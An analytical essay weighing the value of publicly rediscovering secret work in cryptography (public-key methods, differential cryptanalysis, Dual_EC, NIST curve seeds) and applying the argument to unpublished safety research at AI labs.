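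It is harder to say when the practical schemes would otherwise have been discovered, because their public discoverers depended on one another. Merkle came across a draft by Diffie and Hellman in February 1976 and sent Hellman his own. Hellman worked out the key exchange that May. Diffie, as quoted by van Oorschot, described it as another way of solving the problem Merkle had worked on. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were looking for a system that fitted Diffie and Hellman's description. If they had failed, the public would have had a sound replacement by 1984 at the latest, when Taher ElGamal, another of Hellman's students, built both encryption and signatures on the arithmetic of Diffie–Hellman.

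Van Oorschot also reports that Diffie presented the key exchange in his conference talk in June 1976, although the written paper did not include it. The talk came two months before the date on Williamson's note. On the dated evidence, GCHQ therefore had no lead on this result, and only Ellis's recollection supports one.

The value of the public discovery depends on whether a later one would have delayed the use of public-key cryptography. Adding up only the benefits received before the date it would otherwise have been publicly discovered doesn't measure this, because hardly anyone used it between 1976 and 1978. Suppose the technology eventually became worth 10 units a year. If a later discovery had delayed every use by seventeen months, the public would have lost about 14 units. If use had to wait for fast computers and the web anyway, the public would have lost almost nothing.

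A seventeen-month delay in the public discovery would probably have mattered little, because widespread use had to wait much longer than that for cheap computing and the web. A delay until GCHQ released its papers would have mattered a great deal. Commerce on the web would have begun in the mid-1990s without a public method for strangers to agree on a key, and cryptographers would then have needed time to test one. So the public discovery was worth a lot, but any one discoverer probably made much less difference.

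Merkle's work therefore weakens the claim that Diffie and Hellman were indispensable, but GCHQ's work does not, because the public could not have learned anything from it. Merkle, Diffie and Hellman all deserve credit for solving a hard problem without access to the secret solution, and a rival's success does not make the problem easier. Merkle has the strongest complaint about how others divided the credit. *A Matter of Agreement* (2016) notes that Hellman wanted Merkle's name on the key-exchange algorithm and that Merkle is on its patent, but the 2015 Turing Award went only to Diffie and Hellman.

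### From nuclear tests to shopping

Before public-key cryptography, distributing keys took a large organisation. According to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, banks employed vetted dispatch riders to carry keys around the country in padlocked briefcases, and the American government moved tons of key material every day.

Public-key methods were slow to replace this. Van Oorschot finds that they had little noticeable effect on society in their first decade, when computers were too slow and the main users were government laboratories. Bankers were still wary of the new algorithms in the early 1990s. Lotus Notes, office software that included RSA encryption and signatures from 1989, was an early commercial success and had more than 114 million licences by 2005.

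The turning point came in March 1995, when the Netscape browser added the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), the forerunner of Transport Layer Security (TLS). A shop's website sends the browser its public key, together with a signed statement of whose key it is. The two computers use public-key methods to agree on a fresh key, which an ordinary cipher then uses to protect the credit-card number. The customer and the shop need no earlier contact. By early 2020, American Firefox users loaded more than 90% of pages over such connections. In April 2016 WhatsApp, which had between one and two billion users, turned on encryption for messages between them.

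The Register's *RSA encryption could have been British* valued the company founded by RSA's inventors at about $2.5 billion. The article also reported that GCHQ admitted it would probably have acted differently had it known what the algorithm would be worth.

Not all of this depended on public keys. The European mobile-phone system put a secret key on each customer's SIM card and relied on the phone companies to protect the other copies, so it encrypted calls on a huge scale using only conventional ciphers. Banks could probably have continued in a similar way, since they already have a relationship with each customer. This is harder for sales between strangers, because every shop and buyer would have to trust some central office with their keys. Even with public keys, no secure email system works across all providers, mainly because nobody has found a good way to establish which key belongs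 to which of the world's email users.

### What others built on the published idea

Some of the value came from results that GCHQ did not have, most importantly digital signatures. Van Oorschot calls them the "unsung impact hero" of public-key cryptography, and software updates are a good example of why. A company signs an update once, and any number of computers can check the signature with the same public key before installing it. Microsoft's update system was reaching 300 million users by 2006. With conventional methods, Microsoft would have had to share a separate secret key with each user's computer and protect all of those keys.

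Loren Kohnfelder, an undergraduate at MIT, proposed certificates in 1978. In a certificate, an authority that both sides trust signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular person or website. This prevents the impersonation that worried Ellis in 1977, and every secure website now has a certificate.

In 1985 Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller independently proposed doing the arithmetic on elliptic curves, which give the same security with shorter keys and less computation. Diffie–Hellman and ElGamal's schemes can use these curves, but RSA cannot. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the NSA's surveillance in 2013, the elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman spread to about 90% of TLS connections. In 2018 TLS stopped using RSA to send keys. Anyone who records RSA traffic and later steals the website's private key can read it all, whereas in Diffie–Hellman both sides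 can choose fresh secrets for each conversation and delete them afterwards. Sending a key by RSA is the use closest to Cocks's scheme, so on the web a later public method has replaced the one that GCHQ discovered first.

Other researchers found uses that neither GCHQ nor Stanford had in mind. David Chaum's 1981 design hides who sent a message by wrapping it in several layers of public-key encryption, which a chain of computers removes one at a time. This design inspired Tor, an anonymous browsing network to which between two and eleven million addresses connected daily around 2018. The anonymous inventor of Bitcoin defined an electronic coin as a chain of digital signatures.

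### Scrutiny and a new field of research

Publication also let far more people try to break the schemes, which nobody had proved secure. Williamson could not take his doubts to anyone outside the closed community. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman received 7,000 requests for their report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). Adleman (2024) remembers odd addresses among them, such as "The Bulgarian Department of Security", in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*.

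Public attacks separated the strong schemes from the weak ones. The knapsack schemes failed, while RSA survived with longer keys. The Register mentions a Swedish team that won £10,000 by solving a 512-bit challenge from Singh's *The Code Book*, and results like this show users which keys are too short. By 2014, Belgium's electronic identity cards were using 2,048-bit RSA keys. Public scrutiny takes time, and the bankers' long hesitation suggests that starting early was worthwhile even when few people used the schemes.

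The people who did this work were mostly new to the subject. There was little public literature on cryptography before 1976. Merkle, in *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, recalls that in 1974 the problem had no name and that talking to people about it only confused them. Within a decade there were conferences and doctoral students, and undergraduates like Kohnfelder could make lasting contributions. The share is hard to quantify, but much of the later value came from people the first papers drew in, whereas a secret report could reach only people who already worked for the agency or its allies.

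Ellis reportedly acknowledged the difference. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) repeats one version of his conversation with Diffie, in which Ellis said that "you people made much more of it than we did". Ellis's memo on their first meeting does not include this remark, but the two met many times, so he may have said it later.

Diffie has become more sceptical of the British work since then. He told iTnews in *Crypto man* that he had found no solid evidence that Ellis or his colleagues understood its significance. This goes too far, since Ellis had at least seen that it could be used to distribute keys, but the record of what each side did with the idea broadly supports Diffie's view.

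### The attempt to restrict publication

The NSA was very unhappy when academics rediscovered public-key cryptography, and it would have had no reason to be if the rediscovery had added nothing. An internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes says that the agency regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified, and "now it was out in the open".

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking arms export law, and that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". Reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

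In a memo, Hellman asked John Schwartz, Stanford University's lawyer, whether he could keep publishing. Hellman accepted that secrecy had served the Allies well in the Second World War, when they could improve their own ciphers without helping the enemy improve theirs. But he argued that businesses now needed encryption too, and that weak commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. He had already tried to avoid the areas the NSA considered sensitive, but its staff would not tell him what they were.

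Schwartz concluded that publication was legal. He added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman if the government prosecuted him, but said "we can't go to jail for you". Three days later, on 10 October 1977, Hellman spoke at a symposium at Cornell University. His students Merkle and Steve Pohlig were due to present their own work, but Schwartz thought a court case would be harder on them, so they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their talks.

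According to Ellis's list of references, Merkle and Hellman's paper on knapsack schemes was presented at the same symposium. GCHQ had not anticipated those schemes. If the threat had worked, it could have suppressed work that was new to the insiders as well as work they already knew, because outsiders could not tell which was which and the NSA would not help them.

Meyer was only one employee, but the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, soon took up the problem himself. He was puzzled at first, because the only buyers of encryption he knew of besides governments were drug dealers. He visited researchers in California and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computers, a problem the NSA had not yet noticed. An internal panel then told him the damage was serious enough to require action. Inman sought a law to restrict research, modeled on the one for atomic energy, but the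 agency's history calls the bill "dead on arrival".

Research funding gave the NSA another means of control. It reviewed applications that involved cryptography to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American mathematics. It had let through the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because the wording was so general that, according to the history, "the Agency did not spot the threat". When Adleman applied for a grant in 1980, the NSF told him that the NSA would pay for the part on cryptography. Adleman feared that his work would be classified and called Gina Kolata, a reporter at *Science*. Within hours, Inman called him to say that there might have been a small misunderstanding.

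Officials from the NSA and the NSF met the White House science adviser on 9 October 1980 and agreed that both agencies would fund cryptography. Researchers who took NSA money would have to show the agency their papers before publication, though the NSA did not expect to classify them. Adleman chose NSF funding.

Inman also set up a voluntary system under which authors could send papers to the NSA for review. It lasted about ten years and then, he said, "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox to restrict a paper by one of the company's scientists. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reports that John Gilmore, a computer consultant, obtained a copy and sent it to more than 8,000 sites.

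The NSA's resistance is strong evidence that it did not believe the second premise. Its officials already knew of the British work and still feared that publication would change what companies and foreign governments could do, though their fears may have been exaggerated.

### Measurements of what secrecy costs

Economists have studied thousands of secret inventions together, which helps because a single history cannot show what would have happened without secrecy. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in 25. The applications covered subjects including radar, synthetic materials and cryptography. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patents and go to prison. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

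*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used this sudden release to study the effects of secrecy. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, so Gross could compare long and short periods. He identified the secret applications in the records of three wartime agencies and linked them to data on almost 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out patents from the atomic-bomb project, most of which stayed secret after the war.

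Later patents were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time. In an earlier version of the study, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). Gross attributes the gap to a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. A case study of the chemical company Du Pont suggests that secrecy kept some inventions off the market for a time.

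The patent office may have chosen less carefully in the first years, so some of the 15% could reflect weaker inventions. But other studies also suggest that disclosure encourages invention. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, matched inventions under later secrecy orders with similar ones that were free to circulate. They found far fewer follow-on inventions for the secret group, measured by either citations or similar wording in patents. According to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, patenting and research spending rose after a change in American law made patent applications public sooner, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned that the change would stifle invention.

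These studies measure the loss from keeping an invention secret, not the value of discovering it again, but the two are closely related because an independent public discovery ends the secrecy. The public lost something by not having the wartime inventions, even though the inventors and their government had them. The loss from keeping public-key cryptography secret could have been much larger than the 15%, because a citation count gives an obscure follow-up the same weight as digital signatures, and a typical wartime patent did not open up a new field.

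### The case for secrecy

Gross also found that the policy achieved its purpose. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended. An enemy who read everything published in America would have learned little about these inventions, which may have justified the loss of follow-on work.

Ellis's view that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know little about it rests on similar reasoning. An agency that reads foreign messages loses a source whenever a foreign government adopts a cipher the agency cannot break, which is what worried Inman. Diffie and Landau write in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that a quarter-century later, intelligence and police agencies still expected to lose sources to commercial cryptography. Criminals also benefit from public cryptography. Van Oorschot cites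 a 2018 study in which 10% of malware samples used TLS to hide their communications. Disk encryption can also keep police from reading data they have a warrant to search.

Duncan Campbell, writing in Times Higher Education, thinks the success of academic cryptography refutes Ellis. It does if "value" means value to everyone, but Ellis was describing the value to an agency with adversaries, and the benefits of encryption to banks do not show that GCHQ benefited. Even by Ellis's standard, GCHQ had little to gain from secrecy in this case, because it was not using the idea to protect its own messages and could only deny it to others.

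This argument doesn't support the second premise. Someone who believes that publication deprived Western governments of valuable intelligence believes that it had large effects, some of them bad. The public benefit in the value formula must then be net of those losses, and it could in principle be negative.

The available evidence suggests the agencies lost less than they had feared. Inman said that demand for encryption outside governments grew much more slowly than he had expected, so less foreign traffic became unreadable. Hellman pointed out that people who use strong ciphers often choose bad keys or make other mistakes. Bomgardner, writing for the NSA's own history centre, concludes that the agency continued to carry out its mission successfully, often with the help of academics such as Diffie. None of them gives figures, and agencies are least likely to release the records that could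 show which sources they lost.

Inman has since changed his mind. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak commercial security can do.

Hellman has moved the other way, though not as far. He still thinks he would have done most of what he did, but it troubles him that he decided to publish and only then found reasons for it. He recognised the same habit in a film about the scientists who kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat, and said that his own discovery "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

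## What the public discovery of differential cryptanalysis was worth

GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography gave the public almost nothing, so the second premise was easy to reject there. Differential cryptanalysis is a harder test because IBM had used its secret knowledge of the attack to design DES to resist it. DES was therefore already protecting banks and other civilian users from the attack when Biham and Shamir published it in 1990.

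### What DES users already had

Biham and Shamir's results for DES with randomly filled S-boxes give an estimate of the size of this hidden benefit. In 97% of cases, an attacker would need only about a million pairs of chosen messages to find the key. The chip that would need about eighty years for the attack on the real S-boxes could encrypt all of these messages in about half a minute.

The second premise is therefore nearly true for people who used DES exactly as the government published it. In terms of the value formula, secret use already gave them almost all the security that publication could have.

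Researchers learned from the public discovery which improvements to DES were worth making. Some had proposed giving each of the sixteen rounds its own independent key bits, which would lengthen the key from 56 bits to 768. Nobody could try 2^768 keys, but Biham and Shamir showed that differential cryptanalysis would break this version in at most 2^61 steps, only 32 times the work of trying every key of ordinary DES.

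### Ciphers without the protection

IBM's precautions did not protect altered versions of DES, and other designers did not know which features they had to keep. Ingrid Schaumüller-Bichl proposed GDES, a faster variant that kept the original S-boxes but applied them to a larger block. She argued that it was as secure as DES, but Biham and Shamir broke it with six encryptions in less than 0.2 seconds.

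They also made smaller changes to DES and worked out how many chosen messages the simplest form of their attack would then need:

| Version of DES | Chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2^58 |
| S-boxes reordered so that the first, seventh and fourth are neighbours | 2^46 |
| Addition instead of XOR where the key enters the scrambling function | 2^45 |
| One S-box entry changed | 2^38 |
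| Random S-boxes, in 97% of cases | 2^21 |

The refined attack lowers the first figure to 2^47. Any figure below 2^56 beats trying every key, so each of the changes makes a cipher that resists the simple attack vulnerable to it.

Changing a single entry is the most striking example, because the eight S-boxes contain 512 entries in total. If the first entry of an S-box is copied into the third position, two inputs that differ only in one of the middle bits give the same output, which IBM's criteria had ruled out. The attacker then needs a favorable result at one S-box instead of three, and the chance of getting through two rounds rises from 1 in 234 to 1 in 32. An engineer might also easily have replaced XOR with addition, believing that the more complicated operation would strengthen the cipher.

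Designers who started afresh had no protection at all. The Japanese company NTT designed FEAL to run quickly on small processors, and its designers described it as better than DES in several respects. Its history is a series of repairs:

1. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke the original four-round version with between 100 and 10,000 chosen messages. The designers replaced it with an eight-round version.
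2. In 1990 Sean Murphy reduced the number of messages needed for the four-round version to twenty. (Coppersmith describes this as an attack on the eight-round version, but the title of Murphy's paper names FEAL-4.)
3. Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version with fewer than 2,000 messages, and later with about 128. The designers then allowed any even number of rounds and suggested 16 or 32.
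4. Biham and Shamir found an attack faster than trying every key for any version with up to 31 rounds.

A 32-round version does eight times as much work as the original, so FEAL's users had to give up much of the speed that had made it attractive.

Ralph Merkle had the same trouble. He was as capable as anyone outside the agencies, but he could not guard against an attack he had never heard of. Biham and Shamir broke the sixteen-round version of his fast cipher, Khafre, on a personal computer within about an hour. They broke the weaker version of his hash function, Snefru, in three minutes. A hash function condenses a long message into a short number, and people usually sign that number instead of the whole message, so anyone who can find two messages with the same number can move a signature from one to the other.

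All these designers gained from the publication. IBM's secret work had not helped them, so the rediscovery was worth as much to them as a first discovery would have been. But Den Boer and Murphy had already come close to the method, and somebody would probably have generalised it within a few years if Biham and Shamir had not. The public discovery as a whole was therefore worth considerably more than Biham and Shamir's own contribution, which may have been to bring it forward by a few years.

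### Designing against a known attack

Once the attack was public, researchers could test proposed defences against it, and the most obvious one failed. Several researchers had suggested S-boxes in which every output difference was equally likely, so that no guess would be better than another. Biham and Shamir calculated that DES with such S-boxes could be broken with about 2^30 pairs of messages, and would be weaker than the original even with 29 rounds. One of the sixteen possible output differences is zero, so in these S-boxes a difference would disappear a sixteenth of the time, and an attacker could cancel it with a single active S-box. IBM had accepted an uneven distribution to prevent this. Without the publication, somebody might have built a cipher with the uniform S-boxes.

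FEAL also led researchers to linear cryptanalysis, which IBM had not guarded against. The attack on FEAL that Matsui and a colleague presented in 1992 did not require chosen messages. Biham and Shamir report that five known messages were enough for the four-round version, and about 33,000 for the eight-round one. Nobody can say whether Matsui would have gone on to attack DES without the public work on both ciphers. But outsiders had gone further than IBM within about three years, contrary to the second premise's implication that nothing new follows from a rediscovery.

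The full benefit came with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES. NIST chose it in an open competition between 1997 and 2000, and the rules asked each team to analyse its cipher against known attacks. The teams could not have included differential cryptanalysis if it had stayed secret. The winners, the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed their cipher so that they could prove limits on differential and linear patterns.

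Their argument about differences uses the same kind of counting that IBM had done in private. AES has at least ten rounds, and any pattern across four of them involves at least 25 active S-boxes. The attacker's chance at each is at most 1 in 64, so the chance for the whole pattern is at most 1 in 2^150. AES works on blocks of 128 bits, so only 2^127 pairs of blocks have any given difference, and an attacker who encrypted them all would still not expect any pair to follow the pattern.

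The NSA could have strengthened the new standard quietly, as it had helped to do with DES. But then the Belgian designers would have had to accept unexplained changes from a foreign intelligence agency, and so would everybody who used the cipher.

### Hidden strengths and hidden weaknesses

Many people suspected that the makers of DES kept quiet about its design to hide a trapdoor, a weakness that would let them read other people's messages, but Coppersmith replies that they were hiding strengths.

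Outsiders could not tell from the tables alone whether the designers had planted a trapdoor or built in a defence. In 1976 Hellman, Diffie and their colleagues found regularities in the tables which showed that somebody had chosen the entries for a purpose, but either purpose would have left such regularities. IBM's assurances did not settle the matter, because a company that had planted a trapdoor would have given the same ones.

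Differential cryptanalysis let outsiders test whether the unpublished design rules had served only to weaken DES. If they had, random tables should have resisted the attack at least as well, but they did far worse. The regularities that had looked suspicious now seemed to be the result of careful work. Biham and Shamir could therefore write in 1990 of the "crucial role" of the design rules, before anyone at IBM had confirmed it.

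The test covers only one attack, though, so the S-boxes could resist differential cryptanalysis and still contain a trapdoor based on something else. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether theirs was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to say, but added that he still thought the cipher viable. An outsider with only his word to go on would have learned little from that answer. Further reassurance came from Matsui and others, who went on attacking DES in public and found no practical shortcut.

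The public discovery of differential cryptanalysis gave DES users more confidence in the cipher, even if it made their messages no safer. That confidence had practical value because people who wrongly distrust a sound cipher may replace it with a worse one. A bank worried about trapdoors in DES, for example, would have made a poor choice by switching to FEAL.

### The Dual_EC generator

A later contribution from the NSA had a much less innocent explanation. Encryption needs random numbers for its keys, and most computers stretch a small amount of real randomness into a long sequence by calculation. In June 2006, NIST standardised four ways of doing this. One of them, Dual_EC, came from the NSA, although the published documents did not mention the agency. Schneier wrote in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* that the NSA's involvement was "not sinister in itself", and the history of DES supports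 him on that point.

Dual_EC depends on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out which number somebody used is infeasible. Each step of the generator starts from a secret internal number:

1. It multiplies P by the internal number and uses the result to get a new number, r.
2. It multiplies Q by r, drops sixteen bits from the result, and releases the rest as output.
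3. It multiplies P by r to get the internal number for the next step.

The standard did not say where Q came from. At a conference in August 2007, the Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson explained why this mattered in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. Some number e must exist for which e × Q = P. An attacker who knows e can take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing bits, and so recover the point r × Q. Multiplying that point by e gives r × P, which contains the next internal number. The attacker can then calculate everything the generator will produce, including secret keys.

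Shumow and Ferguson tested this by choosing their own Q, for which they knew the answer. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the internal number. Whoever chose the official Q could easily have done the same, but might also have discarded the answer. Shumow and Ferguson explicitly said they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door.

Outsiders could check the S-boxes of DES against a known attack because the published tables contained everything they needed. For Dual_EC, they could prove only that a back door was possible. Any proof that someone held the key was inside the NSA. NIST replied to Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone held it, and kept the generator in the standard. In 2008 Shumow himself called an exploit "possible but improbable", according to the cr.yp.to blog.

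In September 2013, newspapers reported that memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reports that cryptographers, who had considered the generator dead since 2007, were most surprised that dozens of commercial software libraries still offered it and that the security company RSA used it by default in one of its products. Reuters reported that December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default. Public analysis had warned users about the generator, but that was not enough to get it removed from commercial products.

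Generating Q by a public procedure would have made it very hard for the designers to know the secret number. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, told him that such a procedure could have produced it, but that "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later said he had not understood the significance at the time.

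Dual_EC is also a small test of the second premise, because Shumow and Ferguson were not the first to find the weakness. Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom had found it by January 2005, and Ferguson reported it to a standards committee that year. Certicom applied for patents on exploiting the weakness and on avoiding it. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the NSA knew of the weakness by 2005, and a patent application that described it became public in July 2006. Certicom never drew attention to it, and cryptographers continued to discuss the generator's slowness and slight biases. The danger became widely known through the August 2007 talk, which repeated a result that insiders had known for more than two and a half years.

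The damage also went beyond the NSA's own use. Juniper, a maker of network equipment, put Dual_EC in its routers with a Q it chose itself. According to the cr.yp.to blog, an intruder then altered Juniper's code to substitute a different Q. A reviewer could not have told from the new value whether it was safe.

Knowing who had vouched for a design would not have helped either. Richard George, who had checked DES for the NSA, challenged researchers in 2014 to show that they could exploit Dual_EC "in real life". A paper at the USENIX Security conference demonstrated attacks on working software, though the researchers had to substitute their own values of Q.

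### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA also supplied numbers for a widely used set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. Each curve came with a "seed", an arbitrary string of twenty bytes. Anyone could hash the seed and check that the result gave the curve's parameters. The hash prevented the designers from choosing a curve directly, but they could have tried many seeds until they found a curve with a weakness that only they knew about, and nobody explained where the seeds came from.

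*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook 2026) points out that people had some reason to worry, because the same agency, the NSA, was behind Dual_EC. The insiders could no longer clear the matter up. NIST told a researcher in 2019 that it had no documents on the question, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The usual story was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had hashed an English sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the exact words. He died in 2023. The argument being tested assumes that insiders still have any result they once had, but in this case they had lost the information needed to explain the curves.

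In October 2026 a team at Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to find out how the NSA had generated the seeds for the ECDSA curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the NSA started an ordinary random-number generator from the computer's clock, took twenty bytes at a time, and rejected each candidate until one gave a suitable curve. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began in the early hours of 16 August 1997.

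Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, wrote his own program and reproduced the seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) also calculates how much room the method left for manipulation. The only technique described for planting a weakness in the curves would have relied on about 2^70 possible seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2^26, so even if the NSA could have started the generator at any of them and picked any of the first sixteen suitable candidates, it would have had only about 2^30 choices.

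The method produces about twice as many suitable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda allowed for this by counting sixteen candidates for each starting time, so it doesn't affect the conclusion.

The answer changed little for specialists, most of whom already trusted the curves. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that a weakness of this kind was unlikely to have gone unnoticed through so many years of public study. But Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, writes that such doubts weaken trust in the systems that protect the web. Valsorda thinks the speculation did harm, and he now recommends these curves over their main rival. The reassurance came late, since new methods designed to resist quantum computers are about to replace the curves. It came late for DES too, because IBM explained the design only four years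 before the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine could find DES keys.

| Contribution | Standard since | Unexplained part | What settled the question | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes | 1977 | Rules behind the entries | Public attack in 1990, IBM's account in 1994 | Protection against a secret attack |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | 2000 | Source of the seeds | Reconstruction in 2026 | Ordinary random numbers |
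| Dual_EC | 2006 | Source of Q | Public attack in 2007, leaked memos in 2013 | Apparently a deliberate back door |

The NSA was involved in all three, and each time the public received numbers without reasons. One contribution made users safer, another was harmless, and the third, Dual_EC, made them less secure, so neither trusting nor distrusting the agency would have been right in every case. Outsiders can't tell unexplained help from sabotage until they can test it, which usually requires knowledge that insiders may already have. Rediscovery gives outsiders that knowledge, which is a benefit even when the secret work was well meant.

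### Whether publication helped attackers

Publishing an attack also teaches it to people who want to use it. For DES, this danger was small, because the attack needed so many chosen messages that Coppersmith considered it infeasible. An attacker who could only collect messages with known contents would need about 2^55 of them. Building a machine to try every key was far more practical.

Biham and Shamir pointed out that the attack was more threatening than its size suggests, because it works even if the messages were encrypted under many different keys. Changing the key often is therefore no defence. A thief who wants to forge a transfer of millions of dollars needs to find only one key while it is still valid. But the thief still needs the same enormous number of messages, and worried users could encrypt three times with two keys, as some already did.

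However, eight-round FEAL, a weaker cipher, could be broken with 128 chosen messages. These come to one kilobyte of text, which an attacker might well be able to slip into somebody's traffic. Anyone still using that version in the early 1990s was in more danger from ordinary criminals after publication than before. Publication also gave those users a reason to switch, but those who did not follow the research would have been exposed without knowing it.

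FEAL's users had not been safe before publication, however. The NSA had known the attack since the early 1970s and could have used it against FEAL as soon as NTT introduced the cipher. Other agencies may have known it too. The benefit from secret use in the value formula is therefore negative for FEAL's users, which makes publication worth more to them. If the NSA was reading foreign traffic this way, their gain from publication was a loss to the NSA.

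Secrecy also increased the harm that publication eventually did. GDES, FEAL and Khafre all came after 1974, and by then the IBM team knew how to test a cipher against the attack. If IBM had published its criteria along with DES, the designers of the three later ciphers could have found the weaknesses before anyone relied on the ciphers.

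## What is known about unpublished safety research in AI labs

The argument carries over from cryptography to AI only if AI labs already have safety results that outsiders may later find. GCHQ left dated reports, and IBM left a cipher that anyone can check against its designers' account. The evidence about AI labs is weaker, consisting mostly of remarks by current and former employees, one newspaper investigation, one researcher's estimate, and outside assessments partly redacted by a lab.

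### What employees say about publication

The most direct statement comes from Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes him as writing in July 2025 that many people at the company develop safety systems but that "most of the work which is done isn't published". He was defending OpenAI's safety record at the time, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its secrecy.

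French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. He saw less work on theoretical risks, such as AI systems that seek power. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says the company does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Both can be right if OpenAI publishes most of a small body of work on existential risk and little of a much larger body of work on practical risks.

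Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, had a different experience from Gao's. He says he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao accepts that his experience may be unusual and that an average colleague doing the same work might feel more pressure.

Two other former OpenAI employees spoke anonymously. One, a policy researcher, said approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution. The other said the Superalignment team, a safety group that OpenAI has since disbanded, was mostly free to publish. They added that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which could spread a lab's unpublished results to other labs.

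The main source on Google DeepMind is an April 2025 *Financial Times* investigation. It reported a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and said that researchers had to convince several staff members before they could publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to the researchers, DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Some of this may have been safety research, but the restrictions apply to AI papers in general, so they don't show how many safety results DeepMind has delayed.

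The evidence on Anthropic comes from two anonymous researchers there. One said in late 2023 that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even if this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers are "generally very free to publish things", though teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The inquiry left its author with the impression that Anthropic decides case by case and leans towards publishing. Employees have an interest in making their company look open, so their admission that some work stays internal is more convincing than their description of the policy.

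Together, the accounts make it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic leave some safety research unpublished, and probable that DeepMind does. They don't give even a rough figure for how much. The closest is French-Owen's "most", which depends on what he counted as safety work.

### Why labs might keep work internal

The inquiry lists many possible reasons for not publishing. Most are guesses about motives, and only a few have support from people who worked at the labs:

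| Possible reason | Evidence that labs act on it |
|---|---|
| Writing a good paper takes too much time | An anonymous Anthropic researcher |
| Competitors could use the result | Former DeepMind researchers, in the *Financial Times* |
| The result would make the company look bad | The same researchers, and two former OpenAI employees |
| The method would also make models more capable | The inquirer's impression of Anthropic's policy |
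| Routine engineering seems too minor for a paper | Conjecture |
| Details of a successful attack would help criminals | Conjecture |
| Models trained on papers about misbehaving AI might copy the behaviour | Conjecture |
| An early finding might cause a false alarm | Conjecture |
| Customers would value "the only safe lab" | Conjecture, with a parallel in the car industry |
| The lab would have a head start if regulation tightened | Conjecture |
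| The result would bring more credit once the public worried more about AI | Conjecture |
| The method costs too much to use, and publishing it would draw attention to that | Conjecture |

The commercial reasons matter most for a comparison with GCHQ and IBM, because they would lead a lab to guard a result deliberately. The best evidence for them comes from the driverless car industry. In April 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues published interviews with people who work in that industry, and found that companies kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

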